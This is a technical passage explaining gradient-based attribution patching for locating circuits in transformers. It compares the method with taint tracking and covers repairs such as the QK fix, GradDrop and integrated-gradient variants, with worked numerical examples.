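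The two sets of scores agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 on the same example, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When Li and Subramani used each method to select the components for a task, only 23% of the components chosen by either method were chosen by both. With this much disagreement, at least one of the methods must be ranking components inaccurately. The choice of multiplier therefore matters a great deal, even among methods with the same basic formula.

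### Scoring connections between components

A high score for a head doesn't show which later components use its output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) instead scores the connections between components, using a method called edge attribution patching. An edge runs from one component's output to a later component's input, for example from a head in the first layer to the query of a head in the second. Patching an edge replaces the sender's contribution to that one receiver, while every other receiver still gets the clean output.

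There are far more edges than components, but they need no additional passes. The input to a later component is the sum of everything that earlier components have added to the residual stream. Raising any term of a sum by a small amount raises the total by the same amount, so every edge into a receiver has the same gradient, namely the gradient at the receiver's input. The estimate for an edge from sender *u* to receiver *v* is

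$$\hat I(u \to v) = \big(u(x_{\text{contrast}}) - u(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}$$

Each edge's score combines the sender's activation difference with the gradient at the receiver. With 100 senders and 100 receivers, 100 differences and 100 gradients are enough to score up to 10,000 edges.

A component's score is the sum of its outgoing edges' scores, because it influences the output only through those edges. If a head has two outgoing edges that score +1 and −1, the head scores zero and looks irrelevant, even though both edges look important.

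Syed and colleagues find a circuit, the small part of a model that carries out a particular task, by ranking all edges by the size of their scores and keeping the top-ranked ones. They compared this method with ACDC, which tests edges with activation patching and removes those that matter little, on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuit better on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did better on the third.

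This is surprising because the scores were inaccurate. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects. A rough ranking was apparently enough to find most of the right edges. The known circuits may also be partly wrong, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, which would make matching them a weaker test than matching the true effects.

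### Path existence and path sums

We can describe both taint tracking and backpropagation with a computational graph. Each value in the calculation is a point, and an arrow runs from each operand to the result it helps produce. A path is a chain of arrows from the source to the sink.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, use the function f = eˣ + (x − y)y as an example. Let x be 3 and y be 1. There are two paths from y to f:

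- Through the difference: raising y by a small amount lowers x − y by the same amount, and the program then multiplies the difference by y, which is 1. This path contributes −1 × 1 = −1.
- Directly into the product: the program multiplies y by x − y, which is 2. This path contributes 2.

The derivative is −1 + 2 = 1. The same recipe works for any differentiable calculation. Multiply the local derivatives along each path, then add up the paths:

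$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\ \prod_{\text{arrows } e \text{ in } p} d_e$$

Here *d* is the derivative of a single operation with respect to one of its operands. For taint labels, replace multiplication with AND and addition with OR:

$$\text{label}(f) = \bigvee_{\text{paths } p}\ \bigwedge_{\text{arrows } e \text{ in } p} t_e$$

The value *t* is true if the propagation rule passes labels along that arrow. The plain OR rule passes labels along every arrow, so the sink has a label exactly when at least one path exists. Exceptions such as TaintCheck's rule for XOR set *t* to false for particular arrows.

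A large network has too many paths to list. If each of 50 layers offers two routes, there are about 10¹⁵ paths. Backpropagation avoids listing them by using the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c). Where paths share a stretch, it adds the parts that differ and multiplies by the shared part once. AND and OR obey the same law, since (a AND b) OR (a AND c) equals a AND (b OR c). A single backward pass could therefore find every input with a path to the sink, just as it finds every derivative.

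Du and colleagues generalize this to any pair of operations that obeys this law and a few others, a structure that mathematicians call a semiring. One of their choices keeps the multiplication but takes the largest path instead of the sum. In the example, the three versions give different results for y:

| Quantity | Along each path | Across paths | Result for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | multiply | add | 1 |
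| Taint label | AND | OR | T |
| Strongest path | multiply | take the largest | 2 |

To test the strongest-path version, they trained a one-layer transformer to tell whether the first number in a list appears again later. The obvious way to do this with attention is to compare the first token's query with the later tokens' keys. As expected, the strongest paths ran through the key of the repeated number. They then applied the method to BERT, an older language model, on a task that requires choosing between verb forms such as "has" and "have". In the last layer, 76% of the strongest-path gradient for the sentence's subject went through the keys.

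These results show where the gradient flows, but Du and colleagues didn't compare them with the effects of patching. The number of steps grows no faster than in ordinary backpropagation, but the method is slower in practice than this suggests because standard software doesn't support the other operations it uses. With their own library, analysing one sentence in a six-layer BERT could take several minutes.

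### Labels for possible derivatives

Numerical programmers use a technique very close to taint tracking to speed up differentiation. The Jacobian of a function is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In many scientific problems, most of its entries are always zero. If a programmer knows which entries these are, one sweep can compute several columns together, as long as no two of them have a nonzero entry in the same row.

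Hill and Dalle (2025), in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, find these zeros by attaching a set of inputs to every value, much like the sets of markings in *Dytan*. They describe finding the zeros as a Boolean version of automatic differentiation. For a value γ that an operation φ computes from α and β, their propagation rule is

$$\mathbf{1}[\nabla\gamma] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}[\partial_1\varphi]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\nabla\alpha] \;\lor\; \mathbf{1}[\partial_2\varphi]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\nabla\beta]$$

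The symbol **1** maps every nonzero number to 1 and zero to 0. In words, γ can have a nonzero derivative with respect to an input only if φ responds to one of its operands and that operand has a nonzero derivative with respect to the input. For addition and multiplication, this is the OR rule.

The sign is "≤" because the marks, like taint labels, can't show when two contributions cancel, so the rule may mark too much. Hill and Dalle accept unnecessary marks because they only slow the computation, by letting fewer columns share a sweep, while a missing mark could make the computed derivatives wrong. Even with unnecessary marks, the number of sweeps can fall sharply. One of their tests, a simulated chemical reaction, has 73,728 inputs and as many outputs. About 99.99% of its Jacobian is zero, so 10 sweeps can replace 73,728.

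A mark can describe every possible input or only the current one. For max(α, β), which returns the larger of two numbers, a global rule marks the result with the inputs of both numbers, since either could be larger. A local rule marks it only with the inputs of the number that is currently larger. The local rule is more precise at the current point, but it misses the effects of larger changes. For example, ReLU, a common activation function in neural networks, is max(x, 0). At x = −1 the local rule gives the result no mark, although raising x to 2 would raise the result from 0 to 2.

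Even the global marks can miss dependences that taint labels would record. Hill and Dalle's rule for rounding passes on no marks, because a tiny change in the input almost never changes the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Yet changing the input from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the rounded value from 0 to 1. A taint tracker should mark this dependence, and its usual rule for one-operand operations does.

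### What follows from a missing label or a zero gradient

A missing label can rule out influence altogether, given two conditions. The sequence of operations must be fixed, and the rules must be complete, meaning that they never drop a label from an operand that can affect the result. To see why, change the source and go through the calculation in order. A value with no label depends only on operands with no label, which are the same as before, so it stays the same too. If we reach the sink and it has no label, no change to the source can have affected it. Put the other way round:

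$$\text{true effect} \neq 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{label} = T$$

The reverse doesn't hold, as the false label on x − x shows.

For programs, the condition about fixed operations is a serious limitation. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues require a taint tracker to guarantee that a secret input cannot affect the output through the operations a run actually performed. They proved that the core rules of several trackers meet this standard, including rules that Schwartz and colleagues had formalized. The standard leaves out influence through branches, so a program can meet it and still leak information.

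A standard transformer has no such branches, so the implication holds without this exception as long as the clean and contrast prompts have the same number of tokens. But the implication is not very informative, because almost every component has a path to the output. The main exceptions are the outputs of last-layer heads and neurons at earlier positions, which have no path to the prediction after the final token.

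A zero gradient does not guarantee that an input has no influence. The function x² has a derivative of zero at x = 0, although any change to x changes the result. A nonzero gradient does imply a path from the input to the output, and therefore a label, because the gradient is a sum over paths and would be zero if there were none. It also implies that a small enough change to the input has an effect, but the particular change that patching makes may have no effect. For example, moving x from −1 to 1 leaves x² at 1, but attribution patching multiplies the derivative at −1, which is −2, by the change of 2 and predicts a fall of 4.

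In *NaN-Propagation*, Sharpe (2025) found these coincidental zeros in engineering software. Computers use the value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results, and in standard arithmetic a calculation with a NaN operand usually returns NaN. Setting one input to NaN and running the program therefore works like a taint label, without changes to the code. Sharpe applied this to a model of aircraft wing weight with 38 inputs and 37 outputs, and found dozens of dependencies that the usual method, estimating derivatives from small changes to the inputs, had missed.

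Sharpe suggests that such zeros are more common than chance would predict because engineers tend to start from designs they expect to be nearly optimal, and derivatives are close to zero near an optimum. NaN propagation has the opposite weakness, since it marks x − x and sin²x + cos²x as depending on x even though both are constant.

Syed and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same problem in transformers. Some researchers use a metric called the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the clean ones. It is zero when the two are identical and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum on the clean run. Every gradient there is zero, so attribution patching gives every component a score of zero, even those that determine the answer. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using other metrics, such as the difference between two logits.

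### Five inputs compared

A made-up function with five inputs shows the main ways in which the methods disagree:

$$y = s(x_1) + (x_2 - x_2) + \left(x_3 - \frac{x_3^2}{2}\right) + 0.3\,x_4$$

Here *s* is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula doesn't include the fifth input, x₅. The clean values are 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the contrast values are −2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. An input's true effect is the change in y when we replace its clean value with its contrast value and leave the other inputs unchanged.

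| Input | Taint label | Attribution patching | True effect | Verdict on the label | Verdict on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | T | −0.003 | −0.88 | correct | false negative: saturation |
| x₂ | T | 0 | 0 | false positive: over-tainting | correct |
| x₃ | T | 0 | −0.5 | correct | false negative: sign cancellation |
| x₄ | T | −0.3 | −0.3 | correct | correct |
| x₅ | F | 0 | 0 | correct | correct |

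For x₁, the logistic function is at 0.9997, where it is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0003. Multiplying this slope by the change of −10 gives an estimated effect of −0.003. The true effect is about 260 times larger because the function drops to 0.12 once x₁ leaves the flat region.

x₃ affects y through two paths. The first term contributes +1 to the derivative and the squared term contributes −x₃, which is −1 at the clean value. These contributions sum to zero, although replacing x₃ lowers y by 0.5. The function is linear in x₄, so the estimate for x₄ is exact. x₅ has no path to y, and both methods correctly give it a score of zero.

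The taint labels mark all three inputs that have a real effect and one that doesn't, so their precision is 75% and their recall is 100%. If we flag every input whose attribution patching estimate is larger than 0.1 in absolute value, we flag only x₄, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%.

The estimates also fail two standards that Sarpong and Commey list for attribution methods, completeness and sensitivity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the total change. Replacing all five values lowers y by 1.68, but the estimates add up to a fall of only 0.30. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for any input that changes the prediction, but x₃ gets a score of zero even though it changes the prediction.

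Combining the two methods doesn't distinguish x₂ from x₃, because both inputs are labeled and have a gradient of zero at the clean values. But only x₃ affects the output. The paths from x₂ cancel everywhere, while the two paths from x₃ cancel only where x₃ equals 1.

The gradient at the contrast values does separate them here. Patching in Nanda's original direction, from the contrast values toward the clean ones, gives estimates of 1.05 for x₁ (the true effect is 0.88), 1 for x₃ (true effect 0.5), 0.3 for x₄ (true effect 0.3), and 0 for x₂ and x₅, which have no effect. Attribution patching now detects all three real effects, although its estimate for x₃ is double the true one. This result depends on the contrast values. If x₁'s contrast value were −8 instead of −2, the logistic function would be flat at both ends, and attribution patching would miss x₁ in either direction.

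## Real effects that the gradient misses: saturation and sign cancellation

Two inputs in the five-input example had real effects but scores at or near zero, one because the function was flat at the clean value and the other because two paths cancelled. Kramár and colleagues found that both problems cause significant false negatives in attribution patching on real transformers, and designed a fix for each. They call the resulting method AtP\*.

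### How softmax saturates

An attention head uses softmax to turn scores into weights. Suppose one key changes and everything else stays the same, so that only that key's score *s* moves. If *R* is the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, the weight on the key is

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + R} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - \ln R)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, or sigmoid, shifted by ln *R*. Its slope is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the weight is one half and approaches zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. At a weight of 0.999 or 0.001, the slope is about 0.001.

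Suppose a head reads "Colosseum" at the last token of the prompt with an attention weight of 0.999, and replacing the key with the one from the contrast prompt lowers the score by 10. The weight then drops to 0.043. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by −10 and predicts a drop of 0.01, which is about 96 times too small. The gradient for the query passes through the same softmax, so its estimate has the same problem.

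The gradient is just as unreliable when an attention weight is near zero. A key with a small weight *w* reaches a weight of one half only when its score rises by about ln(1/w), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001 and 13.8 for one in a million. If the contrast prompt raises the score that far, the head starts attending to a token that previously had almost no weight, but the gradient barely reflects this change.

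The estimate can also be too large. At a weight of 0.5, the slope is 0.25, so if the score rises by 10, the gradient estimate of the weight's rise is 2.5. A weight can't exceed 1, so the true rise is at most 0.5. This error matters less in a search, where activation patching catches false positives.

To see whether saturation happens in practice, Kramár and colleagues compared each component's true rank with its estimated rank in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. Many queries and keys had large true effects but low estimates. These were often the ones whose patching changed the attention weights most, as we would expect if saturation were the cause.

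### Recomputing the attention weights

Attribution patching treats everything after the patched component as linear. Kramár and colleagues' repair for queries and keys, the QK fix, calculates the first step after the component exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. For a query, the steps are:

1. Run the model on both prompts, and keep the queries from the contrast run and the keys from the clean run.
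2. Combine the contrast query with the clean keys and apply softmax. This gives the attention weights that patching the query would produce.
3. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight, and add up.

In symbols, where *k* runs over the keys that the query can attend to,

$$\hat I_{\text{QK}}(q) = \sum_k \big(a_k^{\text{patched}} - a_k^{\text{clean}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}$$

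In the Colosseum example, suppose the head has only one other key to attend to, and the metric's gradient is 3 for the weight on the landmark and 0 for the weight on the other key. The plain estimate for the landmark's key is −0.03. If the metric is the log-probability of "Rome", this corresponds to a drop in probability from 90% to about 87%. Using the exact change in the weights gives an estimate of −2.87, which corresponds to a drop to about 5%. This estimate can still be wrong if later layers respond nonlinearly, because only the softmax step is exact.

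Keys take more work because every later token's query uses them. For a prompt of *T* tokens, there are *T* keys to patch, up to *T* queries that each key affects, and a softmax over up to *T* scores for each pair, so the calculation grows with *T*³. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to *T*² with the sigmoid formula. When one key's score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to each other, so one number describes the change in all the weights. If the weights are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and the first one falls to 0.4, the other two triple, to 0.45 and 0.15. At 1,024 tokens, the formula reduces the work from about a billion steps per head to about a million. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two forward passes.

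Other components don't need this fix. A head's output is linear in its value vectors when the attention weights stay fixed. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues use the activation after the nonlinear function. Patching there gives the same result as patching before it, but the metric is more linear in the activation.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea for connections between token positions. The method replaces one query, key or value, recomputes the head's output exactly at one position, and multiplies the change in that output by its gradient. For a key, this gives a separate score for each later token that attends to it, whereas the QK fix adds these effects together.

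### Averaging gradients along a path

The QK fix works for an operation that the analyst has identified in advance. Integrated gradients, which researchers first developed for scoring inputs, needs no such knowledge. It replaces the gradient at the clean value with the average gradient on the straight line from the clean value to the reference point:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i^{\text{contrast}} - x_i^{\text{clean}})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\Big(x^{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,(x^{\text{contrast}} - x^{\text{clean}})\Big)\,d\alpha$$

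The gradient comes from the clean input at α = 0 and from the contrast input at α = 1. The scores add up to the exact change in the metric when all inputs move together. Plain gradients failed this standard, called completeness, in the five-input example. Sarpong and Commey give completeness as an example of a property that researchers can prove for a method without experiments.

In practice, a computer averages the slope over a few points. For the saturated key, the slopes with the score lowered by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 0.001, 0.007, 0.049, 0.205 and 0.188. Their average is 0.090, so the predicted change in the weight is −0.90. The true change is −0.96, and the prediction from the gradient at the clean value alone is −0.01. Most of the average comes from the two points on the steep part of the curve.

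Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combine this with edge attribution patching, or EAP, the method that scores connections between components. They call the result EAP-IG. For an edge from sender *u* to receiver *v*, the score is

$$\hat I(u \to v) = \big(u(x_{\text{contrast}}) - u(x_{\text{clean}})\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}\bigg|_{\text{blend } k}$$

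Each blend is a mixture of the two prompts' token vectors. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the blends contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean prompt. One forward and one backward pass per blend give the gradients for every edge, so in theory the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. The gradient of the KL divergence isn't zero at most of the blends, so the method also works with this metric, on which plain attribution patching scores every component zero.

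The completeness guarantee doesn't apply to these edge scores, because the activations inside the model generally don't move along a straight line when the token vectors do. The blended inputs also change every component together, while activation patching changes one component and leaves the rest of the run clean. EAP-IG therefore estimates something slightly different from the effect of patching, and only tests can show whether it finds better circuits.

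### How much path averaging helps

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLPs. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well the model does the task when every edge outside the circuit gets its value from the contrast prompt. A score of 1 matches the full model's normal performance, and 0 matches its performance on the contrast prompt.

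EAP-IG did as well as EAP or better on all six tasks, but the size of the gain varied a lot. On a task that asks for the country of a given capital, the gain was at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On a task that asks for a verb that agrees with its subject, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP missed the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, which this task requires.

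The indirect object task asks who receives something in prompts like Nanda's "John gave the bag to". On this task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits that used true activation patching scores rose above 0.8. Path averaging therefore left much of the error on this task uncorrected.

EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the true effects than EAP's did, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task, and its top 50 or so edges overlapped more with the true top edges. However, its total error was not consistently lower, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the true ranking. Accuracy at the top of the list is more useful for finding a circuit than accuracy further down.

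Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that too much of a straight path still lies in flat regions. For one edge in the indirect object task, they found gradients close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Their method instead chooses the path step by step. It computes which small change to the activation would bring the model's output closest to the output for the contrast value, moves a fixed distance in that direction, and takes the gradient there. The score is the average gradient along this path times the difference between the two activations.

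The table compares the three methods on GPT-2 Small, with each circuit keeping 2.5% of the edges:

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Time | Faithfulness, later year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

In the "later year" task, the model has to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". EAP already did well there, so the new path had little to improve. On the indirect object task, EAP-GP gained 17.7 percentage points over EAP-IG but took nearly five times as long.

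EAP-GP's results are more convincing than its explanation. A flat stretch wastes some of the five points, but it doesn't in itself make integrated gradients wrong, because the metric isn't changing there. The adaptive path also loses the mathematical justification for averaging the gradients. On a curved path, each gradient would have to be multiplied by the step taken at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which wouldn't happen if extra steps only made the estimate of an integral more precise.

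Later comparisons support path averaging more broadly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside models, scores both EAP and EAP-IG on 11 combinations of model and task, and EAP-IG scored higher on all of them. The benchmark also tests a version that interpolates the activations of each layer separately, which is closer to what patching does but takes more compute as models get deeper. The version that interpolates only the inputs scored at least as high in 10 of the 11 cases, so the extra compute seems to help very little.

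Accurate scores for individual components can take much more compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared EAP and two versions of EAP-IG with their own method on 12 tasks in two small models. Their method uses gradients with respect to a head's value and output matrices, so it never differentiates the head's own softmax, and it needs no contrast prompts to rank components. On the six tasks they feature, it matched or outperformed the three EAP methods. On the indirect object task, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to a 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, as did EAP-IG's top ten. More than one method therefore seems able to get around saturation for the most important heads in small models.

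Integrated gradients can still give wrong attributions. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several small networks by hand, so the right attributions were known. The networks were LSTMs, an older type that reads one token at a time and uses gates, numbers between 0 and 1, to control what it remembers. Hao kept many of the gates saturated. One task was to detect certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" followed at some point by a "b". In the input "aacb", only the two a's and the b should matter, but methods highlighted the c or missed an a.

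Integrated gradients worked on a simpler counting task, but each of the five methods in the study gave some wrong results. One of them, occlusion, deletes a letter and measures the change. When two "a"s come before the "b", deleting one leaves the other, so the network's answer stays the same. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as influence when either of two inputs is enough.

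A taint tracker would have labeled the saturated key in the Colosseum example, because every softmax weight depends on every score and the OR rule labels the result however flat the function is. The rule also labels keys that no realistic change would make important. A key with a weight of one in a billion needs its score to rise by about 21 before the head gives it half its attention. If the contrast prompt raises the score by only 5, patching the key has practically no effect. The QK fix gives that key an attribution close to zero and the saturated key a large one, while the taint label is T for both.

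### True and spurious cancellation

When opposing paths cancel at every value, as in x − x, the cancellation is true and a score of zero is correct. In spurious cancellation, the estimates cancel but the real effects don't.

Kramár and colleagues describe how this happens in a transformer. Later layers may partly undo a component's direct effect on the output, and the total effect is the sum of its direct and indirect effects:

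$$I(n) = I_{\text{direct}}(n) + I_{\text{indirect}}(n)$$

Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +5.3 and its indirect effect is −4.3, for a total of +1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but estimates the indirect effect as −5.2, the estimated total is +0.1. An error of about 21% in the indirect effect makes the estimated total ten times too small. The larger the opposing effects are compared with the total, the smaller the percentage error that can make the neuron look unimportant.

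Saturation can add to this problem by hiding one of two opposing effects. The gradient then shows mainly the other, and the estimate can have the wrong sign. Something like this may have happened in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which tests attribution patching on two models that control robots, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. In GR00T N1.7, estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, directional changes to the input had the largest positive estimated effect of any type of change, but their true effect was negative. For the other types, the estimates were reasonably close in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones. Attribution patching's accuracy on one model is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

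### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues address spurious cancellation with GradDrop, which runs the backward pass once for every layer. Each pass zeroes the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream, which removes all paths through that layer. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. If the layer carried most of the opposing effect, the component's remaining effect becomes visible.

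With the neuron above in the first layer of a five-layer model, and all of its indirect effect going through layer 3, the five passes give:

| Layer dropped | Remaining paths | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, which contains the neuron | none | 0 |
| 2 | direct, and through layer 3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | direct only | 5.3 |
| 4 | direct, and through layer 3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | direct, and through layer 3 | 0.1 |

GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers *L*:

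$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|$$

The result is 5.6 / 4 = 1.4, which is closer to the true effect of 1 than the original estimate of 0.1. The divisor is *L* − 1 because dropping the neuron's own layer always gives zero, so dividing by *L* would understate the direct effect. The formula therefore multiplies an ordinary average by *L*/(*L* − 1).

The correction is smaller in a deeper model. With 36 layers and the same neuron, 34 passes give 0.1, one gives 5.3 and one gives 0, so the score is only about 0.25. That may still move the neuron up the ranking, which is what matters in a search.

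GradDrop needs *L* backward passes, although reusing intermediate results reduces the compute to about (L + 1)/2 full backward passes. For 36 layers, that is about 18 times the compute of the single backward pass in ordinary attribution patching. The forward passes don't have to be repeated.

It can also create false positives. If the indirect effect were exactly −5.3, patching the neuron would change nothing, but dropping layer 3 would reveal a direct effect of 5.3, giving the neuron a score of 1.3 in the five-layer model. Kramár and colleagues argue that cancellation on this scale is usually too rare to inflate many scores.

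They checked whether cancellation had caused the original false negatives by dividing the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means indirect effects oppose the direct one. For the three most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among components that had a direct effect, and 0 among all components, since most have no direct effect.

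The first two ratios fit the explanation well. If the total effect has the same sign as the direct one, overestimating the indirect effect by 23% would completely hide the first neuron, and 9% would be enough for the second. The third neuron has no direct effect. Two of its indirect effects might have cancelled, but the ratio can't show this. Three neurons are also a small sample, so the better test of GradDrop is whether it finds important components that the plain method misses.

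### Which repair helped in the 2024 experiments

Kramár and colleagues tested both repairs in 2024 on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied queries, keys, values and head outputs separately from neurons, and used three single prompt pairs:

- **Capital and country facts:** "City: Barcelona, Country:" should continue with "Spain", and the contrast prompt has Beijing instead.
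- **Indirect objects:** Michael and Jessica go to a bar, and Michael gives a drink to someone, who should be Jessica. In the contrast prompt, Ashley gives the drink, and the answer is Michael.
- **Random text:** two unrelated passages from a large text collection.

They also used two larger sets of prompts, one with 120 indirect object pairs covering every arrangement of six names and one with 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

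Each method was scored by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects, a measure that heavily penalises false negatives. Plain attribution patching already needed less compute than the alternatives that didn't use gradients. It was only somewhat less effective on the random passages, so its success didn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

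The QK fix helped more than GradDrop with attention components. On the city prompts in the largest model, it accounted for most of the fall in false negatives among them. GradDrop helped most with neurons, where it greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. A small minority of important components still ranked low after both repairs. Finding 90% of the most important components was much faster than finding all of them.

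GradDrop was less useful with many prompts, because whether a component's effects cancel often depends on the prompt pair. A component that the gradient misses on one pair can show up on others. Saturated attention remained a problem across sets of prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using both the QK fix and GradDrop for a single prompt pair. For a set of prompts, they recommend only the QK fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

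These experiments compared rankings, so they don't show how close the estimated effects were to the true ones, or how many false positives the repairs added. On the indirect object prompts, the repaired method did notably worse at estimating the effect of patching clean activations into the contrast run than in the opposite direction, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation.

### Cancellation across prompts and token positions

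Even accurate scores can cancel when researchers combine them. To measure how often a component's true effects cancel across prompts, Kramár and colleagues define a cancellation ratio:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum I(n)\right|}{\sum |I(n)|}$$

The sums run over all prompt pairs. If a component's effects on four pairs are +3, −1, +2 and −2, the ratio is 1 − 2/8 = 75%. They found frequent cancellation on the indirect object prompts, so they take absolute values of the estimates before averaging. However, absolute values lose the direction of the effect and prevent errors from averaging out. Suppose a component has no true effect, and its estimate is off by +0.1 or −0.1 on each pair, equally often. Over many pairs, its signed average is about zero, but its average absolute value is 0.1.

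The same choice comes up within a single prompt. Researchers usually give each component or edge one score for the whole prompt. Li and Subramani, for example, add up the scores from all token positions. The table shows two made-up edges. Edge A has large effects in opposite directions at two positions, and edge B has small effects at 12 positions.

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by position | +10 and −9 | +2 at each of 12 positions |
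| Signed sum | 1 | 24 |
| Sum of absolute values | 19 | 24 |
| Largest absolute value | 10 | 2 |

Summing the signed scores makes edge A look unimportant. Summing their absolute values mostly corrects this, but edge B still ranks first because its many small scores add up. Taking the largest absolute value ranks edge A first.

Haklay and colleagues measured both effects on GPT-2 Small with the indirect object task. They ranked all edges twice, once by summing scores across positions with their signs and once by summing absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. It differed by only 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data, so chance explains little of the gap. Replacing the sum of absolute values with the largest one changed the top 1% by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% by chance.

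If a researcher plans to patch an edge at every position together, the signed sum is the right linear estimate, because the opposing effects would offset each other. The cancellation is misleading if the researcher wants to know whether the edge matters at some position. Haklay and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring and selecting edges separately at each position. On the "later year" task, this gave circuits with similar faithfulness and orders of magnitude fewer edges.

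Two studies from June 2026 looked at the same issue. One of them, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), computed EAP-IG scores at each position in five models. Summing the signed scores across positions lost 7–13% of the total absolute score. This is compatible with Haklay and colleagues' larger figure because the two numbers measure different things. Losing a tenth of the total can change the ranking a lot if the losses fall on a few important edges. The cancellation may have been limited because 64–74% of the total was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

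*DifFRACT* (2026) traces features through image-generating models. Its graphs can have around 10,000 nodes when each position is separate, which is too many for a person to read, so it adds up each feature's signed scores across positions, but only after it has finished searching for contributing features. A feature whose scores cancel therefore stays in the graph, although its combined connection may look weak. If it summed the scores first, the search would miss that feature.

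Scores can also cancel inside a single vector. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that if a model responds linearly, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. One part's effect can then exceed the total only if the rest of the activation has an opposing effect. In a small language model judging a film review, they patched one learned direction in the final activation, a vector of 896 numbers, and the answer changed three times as much as when they patched the whole vector. By their formula, the rest of the vector would have an opposing effect about twice the size of the total.

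Here the smaller number is correct for the whole component, because the model always uses the complete vector. Taking absolute values of the parts would make the component look far more important than it is. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which rewards directions for having a large effect, and they warn against treating a larger effect as stronger evidence that a direction represents a concept.

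Taint labels have no signs, so they can't cancel when they are combined with OR across prompts or positions. But a neuron whose effects cancel exactly gets the same label as one whose effects add up to +1. Activation patching can tell these two neurons apart, but only if their attribution scores are high enough for someone to test them. GradDrop makes gradient attribution behave partly like taint tracking. If it took the absolute value of each path's contribution separately, the score would be zero only when no path carried a gradient, and x − x would get a positive score, just as it gets a taint label.

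## Error from treating the rest of the network as linear

The QK fix and GradDrop still leave a linearization error wherever later layers respond nonlinearly to a patch. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang used a standard calculus formula to measure this error, predict where it is large, and remove part of it.

### The terms that the gradient leaves out

Let *a* be a component's clean activation and δ the change that patching makes to it. A Taylor expansion writes the true effect on the metric *L* as a sum of three terms:

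$$L(a+\delta) - L(a) \;=\; g\cdot\delta \;+\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \;+\; \Phi$$

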